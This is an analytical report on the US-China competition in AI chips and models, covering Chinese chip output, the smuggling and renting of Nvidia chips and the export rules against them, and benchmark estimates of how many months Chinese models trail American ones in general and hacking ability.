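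China can buy most of the bonding machines it needs, since export controls largely don't cover them. But Nvidia is also expected to stack logic dies, starting in 2028 and using a much denser TSMC process. That would increase its lead in transistor density from twofold to nearly fourfold before Huawei's first folded Ascend arrives.

### Chinese chips in use

Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows that the company can build and run a large site with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site's computing capacity grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. It projects 104,000 by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. However, the site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, many of which probably contain TSMC dies and Korean memory, so it is weaker evidence of what China can manufacture.

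Z.ai may have a much larger site. In July 2026, Bloomberg cited an unnamed source who said the company had finished a one-gigawatt data centre equipped only with Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) adds that Z.ai runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

A site's power capacity doesn't show how many chips it holds. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100e, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026. Five clusters of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would equal only about 38,000 H100e. Unless Z.ai's clusters are far larger than reported, most of the site was probably still empty in July.

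There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips. In January 2024, iFlytek released what was reportedly the first language model trained only on Chinese hardware. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% had been trained on Western chips.

The best-documented large training run is Meituan's. The company used a cluster of 50,000 accelerators to train LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Tech Buzz China finds Meituan's account plausible, though nobody outside the company has confirmed it. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and points to the older 910B. If so, the cluster is equivalent to only about 19,000 Nvidia H100s.

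LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model and uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, a word or part of a word. It was trained on 35 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter for each token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

LongCat's training run used about a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Tech Buzz China calculates that the run took about 33 days, so the same cluster would need four and a half years for a run the size of Grok 4's. LongCat performs about as well as smaller Western models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

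China's stronger developers still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of its V4 model's training, but Huawei hasn't said for which stage. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China considers that enough to serve DeepSeek's current users and do much of the refinement after the main training run, but it sees no proof that the main run used Huawei chips.

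Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in inference than in training. Tech Buzz China estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascend chips in inference and eight to ten in frontier training. It also estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support the development of a model on the scale of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Huawei can make in 2026. China could therefore supply one or two such projects from its own production, but it would struggle to supply several competing developers and all their users.

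### Whether China can catch up after 2030

The case that China will catch up starts with its growth. American chip designers had supplied 56 times as much compute as Chinese ones at the beginning of 2024, and 27 times as much by the end of 2025. *2026: On US – PRC Chip Competition* (Cowhig, 2026), a commentary written with ChatGPT, takes these figures from a US congressional commission.

Export controls may have helped Chinese toolmakers. American Affairs argues that without the controls, Chinese foundries would have been reluctant to buy inferior Chinese machines. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, includes a forecast that China has "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might have its own EUV machines and American developers might be running short of electricity.

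McGuire expects the gap to widen. In December 2025 he forecast that Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even in his most aggressive scenario for Chinese production, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. That scenario assumed Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice his central assumption, and Epoch AI now thinks it did. McGuire underestimated Chinese production, but his conclusion has held up, since Huawei's share in 2026 is still just under 4%.

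The most recent data also support McGuire. Cowhig's figures imply that American designers added about 24 times as much compute as Chinese designers during 2025. In 2026 Nvidia alone will make 26 times as much compute as Huawei. The comparisons cover different companies, but they suggest China's relative gains have stalled.

China's chances of catching up after 2030 depend largely on whether it can build EUV machines or stack large logic dies cheaply, and there is little evidence yet on either. Success would still take years to raise production. If Huawei makes 15 million H100e in 2030 and Nvidia's output has stayed at 100 million since 2028, which is a generous assumption for Huawei, Huawei's output would have to grow by almost half each year relative to Nvidia's to draw level by 2035. China could catch up during the 2030s, but that looks unlikely to happen soon after 2030.

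### What a Taiwan crisis would do

All these forecasts assume that TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, keep running. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks to the chip supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so the estimate covers all industries that depend on chips, not only AI. One likely reason for China's greater exposure is that its factories assemble so much of the world's electronics.

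Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output (Insurance Journal, 2026). It did not consider a war imminent.

Counting only AI chips, the United States would lose more production than China if Taiwan's factories stopped. Nvidia depends on TSMC for its 23 million H100e a year, while SMIC's factories are in mainland China. *High stakes in the U.S. China AI chip race* warns that the United States would be much more vulnerable if China became independent of Taiwanese factories first. It says that one TSMC plant in Arizona is operating but that the site is far from replacing production in Taiwan.

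American factories also need Chinese supplies. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) describes American self-sufficiency in chips as unrealistic.

China would lose most of its supply of new Nvidia chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented. The United States and its allies would probably also stop selling China chipmaking equipment, which would make it harder for SMIC and CXMT to expand.

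If the United States received no more AI chips, those already in its data centres would keep working. At the end of 2025 it had computing power equivalent to roughly 16 million Nvidia H100 chips, and China had about 1.9 million. If China added the equivalent of 1 million H100s a year, it would need about 14 years to draw level. It would take less time if SMIC and CXMT managed to expand, or if American chips wore out.

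## How Chinese companies obtain American chips, and the rules against it

Chinese companies obtain American AI chips by buying those that US rules allow, buying smuggled ones, and renting chips in data centres abroad. By the end of 2025, these routes had supplied about 2.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 70% of the compute available to Chinese companies. Huawei and other Chinese designers supplied the rest.

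| Route | Compute by the end of 2025 | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase | 460,000 H100e | not given | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Renting abroad | about 1 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |

On these figures, smuggled and rented chips made up about 55% of China's compute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts their share at "almost half". That estimate dates from November 2026 and may be lower because Huawei had by then produced most of another year's chips.

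### What China can buy legally

The United States first restricted AI chips as a class in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that had both fast links to other chips and a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, using the bit length that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia slowed the chip's links but kept its processing speed, and sold this version in China as the H800.

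The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test for link speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but high memory bandwidth. BIS also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that this requirement still applies, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't get round the controls by buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia.

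China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the Commerce Department required a licence for them too. By Epoch AI's figures, that is about $80,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power. The servers in the largest alleged smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent from the manufacturer, and smugglers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A buyer who mainly wanted speed could therefore pay a smuggler less than half the legal price. This comparison undervalues the H20, whose main attraction is its memory, but it helps to explain why smuggling grew while Nvidia still had a legal chip on sale.

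The H20 ban lasted about three months. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during that time. The US government lifted the ban in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports, and sales didn't resume.

In December 2025 the US government allowed sales to China of the H200, a chip nearly seven times as fast as the H20, which it had banned that spring. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms. Officials now consider applications case by case, instead of presuming they would refuse, if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits. Nvidia's newer B300 exceeds the first, with a TPP of roughly 54,000 to 60,000 based on its 4-bit speed.

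The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order, and shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples before the chips leave the country. Chinese companies that want the chips for sites outside China still face a presumption of refusal.

Few H200s have reached Chinese developers. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November 2026. About 600,000 more were reportedly still in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to allow their import. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the American controls presumably no longer block those chips.

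### The smuggling cases

Smuggling usually starts with an ordinary sale, in which a little-known company, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers containing the chips from a manufacturer. Brokers then send the servers to China, where reselling the chips is legal, so sellers can advertise. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors selling them in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores a month later.

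The best-proven cases are small. The Justice Department's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* reports that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology, and that the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The true volume is almost certainly higher, because the group used six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

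Two far larger cases remain allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged several people at the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, over the diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that allegedly passed them on to China. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. According to Grunewald, the buyer was reportedly a Bangkok company called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total.

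The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has since said that it found "substantially" all the missing chips at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was legal at the time.

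Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. Nobody has proved the claim, and it isn't clear how many of the chips were Megaspeed's.

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 on Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot, a leading AI developer, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The documents list the owner as a drone distributor, which had bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

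### Estimates of the total

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the total separately at each of these two points.

At the supply end, it adds up the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which come to about 282,000 H100e. It subtracts some for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and adds a larger amount for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. At the market end, it multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

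Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on alleged cases, and gets 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is close to the market estimate, even though that estimate has less weight, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is reasonable only if the two methods tend to be wrong for different reasons.

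Epoch AI's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which its central assumption puts at about a quarter. Its 90% range is 10% to 80% in the main text, though a note gives 10% to 60%. If all 282,000 H100e in the alleged cases had reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 350,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2.8 million. The support for the central figure is thin. It draws on studies of tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% are.

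The supply-side estimate also depends heavily on Supermicro and Megaspeed, which account for almost 90% of the compute in the alleged cases. To allow for this, Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the Supermicro servers reached China, but that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did.

Two earlier estimates are lower. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) counted chips and covered only 2024, and ChinaTalk projected that work to the end of 2025. Epoch AI has converted both to make them comparable with its own.

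| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total through 2025 is only 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips, but 47% higher in H100e. Most of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. ChinaTalk assumed that they were mostly H100s in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that about half were faster Blackwells, because both the Supermicro indictment and reporting from the Chinese market mention them. The general agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its market model from CNAS.

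The latest figure is much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December article from SemiAnalysis, states that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The article measures the chips by the power they use and doesn't give the period in which they arrived. 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.9 million H100e at the ratio of compute to power at OpenAI's Abilene site. It would run about 1.1 million if the chips were all H100s, which need roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling. Part of the difference from Epoch AI's median is probably due to another eleven months of smuggling.

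Much of SemiAnalysis's data is private, but some of its evidence comes from public trade records. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes next, whereas China records where the goods were made, so when a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, only China counts it as trade between the two. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because the records include ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence, because the servers that pass through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

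### Renting abroad and the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent from a non-Chinese owner the same chips it was forbidden to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials were mapping these rentals by August 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

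The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that two things are true of the chips' destination:

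- The chips will go into a data centre that serves companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The data centre provides those companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

The threshold is equal to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is only 200 to 220 of Nvidia's B300s, or about three full racks. A Chinese developer limited to 760 H100s would need 37 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but about nine months for one the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0.

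The limit applies to the compute that Chinese customers use, whatever the size of the data centre. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network. The limit also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Unconnected data centres each get their own allowance, but Chinese companies would need at least 1,300 of them to replace the million H100e they rented at the end of 2025.

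Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that expect to keep buying Nvidia chips, but less so to those that need no more.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). American companies can still equip their own data centres in these countries without a licence, subject to monthly reports, but the limit on Chinese customers applies there too.

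The rule has gaps. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so officials will have to distinguish that work from AI training on the same kinds of chip. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This seems to fit the wording of the rule, since a chip installed in Texas has not been exported. The rule could change, because BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

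Even so, the rule had an effect within weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the firm of that name has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also reports the firm's view that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad. That would make it easier to stay below the rule's threshold, because inference, unlike a large training run, can be spread across many small, separate sites.

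If the rule had ended all renting at the end of 2025, China's share of world compute would have fallen from about 14% to 9%. The actual loss will be smaller if BIS grants licences or some operators move the chips into China.

### Whether the controls work

The dispute over export controls is about whether they keep China behind or push it to replace American chips sooner. When the Trump administration approved H200 sales to China, it adopted the chip industry's argument that China already has advanced technology of its own, so American companies should compete for the market. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) also reports that some China experts disagree, arguing that a country with comparable chips would not need to smuggle American ones on this scale.

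The prices of smuggled chips support the experts' view. If buyers pay smugglers well above the manufacturer's price and go without normal support, Huawei's chips are either too few or not a good enough substitute. The House Select Committee on China in the US Congress argues in a report that China's weakness in chipmaking equipment leaves the country with weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud companies and models that lag behind.

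The controls can still leave China with far less compute than it would have bought, even if more than half of what it has came from smuggling and renting. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which Nvidia had deliberately slowed down, so they would surely have bought many more H100s and Blackwells if they could. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are also a less dependable supply, as companies renting from Southeast Asian data centres are now finding out.

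The best evidence that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency is how Chinese suppliers have fared. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers they might not otherwise have won, as American Affairs argues, and probably did the same for Huawei. Chinese chip designers also increased their output faster than their American rivals did in 2024 and 2025, though from a very low base.

Some of that growth depended on dies from TSMC and foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled, so it was not self-sufficiency. China also began trying to replace foreign chips well before October 2022. The government launched its national chip fund in 2014, and the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019.

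Selling American chips can keep China dependent on them only if the Chinese government allows the purchases. Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 did not recover when Washington relaxed its rules, because Beijing restricted the H20 in 2025 and held back most of the H200s in 2026. Beijing appears willing to give up compute now to protect demand for Chinese chips, even though Chinese developers want Nvidia's.

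Beijing's choice also weakens the claim that American controls alone explain China's shortage. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase China's end-of-2025 stock by about a third and equal two-thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026.

For the next two years or so, the controls probably hold China back more than they help it. Huawei's output depends on scarce memory and on SMIC's factories, so extra demand for its chips can't raise production by much before 2028. The argument that the controls push China toward self-sufficiency is stronger for the 2030s, especially for the controls on chipmaking equipment, because Chinese toolmakers need years of orders from Chinese foundries to improve. Selling China more chips in the meantime would add to its compute at once, but could slow its chip industry only if Beijing let the chips in.

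## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The United States has eight or nine times as much AI computing power as China, yet by most estimates from 2026, the first Chinese model to reach a given level of general ability arrives only three to six months after the first American one. In hacking, the delay is usually four to seven months.

Nearly all of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are a fair guide to China's position because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai make the strongest open-weight models, but they would leave out a better Chinese model that its developer kept closed.

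### General ability

Raschka (2026) made the newest estimate on December 3, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models from different dates. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high.

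The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by December Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

The gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. It had been selling access to the model since October 23, only 52 days after Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025.

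Averages over several months are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of four months for January to May 2026, up from three months in 2025. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also estimated a gap of four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer gap. In July 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In a 2026 report, the think tank CNAS estimated the gap at three to 12 months.

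### Hacking ability

Cybersecurity has the most careful tests, because governments worry about it. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025.

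Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same month, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Newspapers widely repeated one result from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives it as 32.2% for K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

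Both percentages come from one benchmark, ExploitBench. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets between triggering a flaw and taking control of the target. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code, while the top American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. However, K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

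UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary, and a newer model soon made them out of date. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October after training it on much less cyberattack material, to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, and that K3 had scored 33%. K3's score is so close to its ExploitBench result that the test is probably ExploitBench or something very similar. If so, Moonshot passed July's American average within three months, even after limiting the model's hacking ability.

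*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot achieved this by keeping K3's base model and adding much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The hacking score is Moonshot's own, but an independent test also found the model to be strong. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, four months before K3.1 Pro went on sale and five months before Moonshot released its weights.

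Epoch AI's estimate dates from between the British one and K3.1 Pro, and is a little less favourable to China. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with closed models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber tests.

| Estimate | Model | Skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months |
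| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4–5 months |

Evidence is mixed on whether Chinese models are weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Epoch AI's figures indicate that they are, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The models and dates differ too much to settle the question.

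### Why the estimates differ

The size of the gap depends heavily on the skill being tested. In the month of its poor ExploitBench result, K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and second on an index from Vals AI, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Across the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with K3, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous scaling01 (2026). Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so they probably favor K3, but it did not produce the two general indices. Epoch AI found in September that open-weight models were also weak at following the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos, trailing by about seven months.

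A percentage gap also depends on how hard the test is. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the best Chinese and American models at about 3%, the lowest on record. A gap that small doesn't show that the models are nearly equal. On an easy test, an American model might answer 97% of the questions correctly and a Chinese model 94%. The gap would be only 3 points, but the Chinese model would make twice as many mistakes, and a harder test might separate the two by 40 points.

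Old tests also stop distinguishing between models. The benchmarks that defined the state of the art in 2023 included simple multiple-choice questions, as SemiAnalysis points out in a history of open models. Every good model now gets nearly full marks on those benchmarks, so the gap they measure between Chinese and American models would shrink to almost nothing.

The measured gap depends almost as much on the date as on the test. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index when it appeared in October, and Willison noted that only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, did better. By December 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, and Moonshot hadn't.

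None of this accounts for models that American companies have but don't sell. Raschka warns that these companies may have privately reached the scores in his comparison earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected cyber defenders, so a comparison of publicly available models leaves it out. Chinese companies also finish models before they release them, and nobody outside the companies knows which side waits longer.

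Estimates can shift by months depending on how they treat Mythos Preview. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Four months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic saw a smaller gap. They found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months before. Anthropic has some interest in making the threat look close, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

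### Turning points into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges the results of many benchmarks into one scale, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That gives a rough way to convert points into time. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the best American model scores 174 and the best Chinese one 167. The Chinese model is 7 points behind:

7 ÷ 14 × 12 months = 6 months

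Epoch AI measured shorter gaps than this rule gives. In 2025, open-weight models trailed by about 7 points on average, which Epoch AI measured as three months. In early 2026 they trailed by 8 points, which is almost seven months under the rule, but Epoch AI measured four.

This is because the best score rises in jumps. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it was released on November 9, 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A hypothetical Chinese model with a score of 166 would have been 8 points behind that day, but it would have matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026), which was only ten weeks old.

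So the same model would be ten weeks behind by one method, which gives the age of the American model it has matched, and seven months behind by the other, which gives about how long it would take to reach 174 at the usual rate of improvement. Raschka's three months for K3.1 Pro is a gap of the first kind, so it doesn't predict when a Chinese model will match Fable 5.2.

### How Chinese developers stay close

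Trailing the leaders by a few months saves a developer little compute. The compute used for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a leading model from three months ago used about two-thirds as much as one from today, and one from six months ago used a little under half. Chinese developers' compute disadvantage is far larger than that, so they must also be getting more out of each chip or avoiding work that the leaders had to do.

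DeepSeek is the best-known example of efficiency. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a few months before, after training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and that model uses all its parameters every time. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives:

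- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek trained a model that matched or beat Meta's on most benchmarks, using less than a tenth of the compute. It put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Much of the saving came from using only a small share of the model's parameters at a time. American developers can also use published methods like this one, so such methods narrow the gap only temporarily.

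The efficiency also shows in prices. UK AISI found that, on hacking tasks DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, the Chinese model cost $0.28 per task and the American one $12.50. Prices exaggerate the difference in compute, though, because American companies may charge a large margin and Chinese ones may sell at a loss. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) says leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment and subsidised compute.

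A follower also starts out knowing some of what the leader had to discover. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning but disclosed that using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length worked very well. DeepSeek therefore knew the approach worked, developed its own method, and released R1 about four months later. Skipping the leader's failed experiments should make it much cheaper to reproduce a successful idea, though Denain and Wu found the evidence for this saving inconclusive.

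Interconnects describes R1 as the work of a company that switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies did, and K3 as the scaling up of known methods with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic or OpenAI. K3 is impressive engineering, but it depends on someone else having found the methods.

If American developers slowed down, China would not necessarily take the lead three months later, even though its models are three months behind. It would lose the examples it now follows and have to search for new methods itself, with much less compute for experiments. Chinese researchers might manage this, and R1 suggests that they can develop methods of their own, but the size of the current gap is poor evidence either way.

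### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the short gap. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from the answers how to write code, use tools or reason through a problem, so the developer needs fewer human experts and less trial and error. Companies commonly distill their own models, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use the method to build competing ones.

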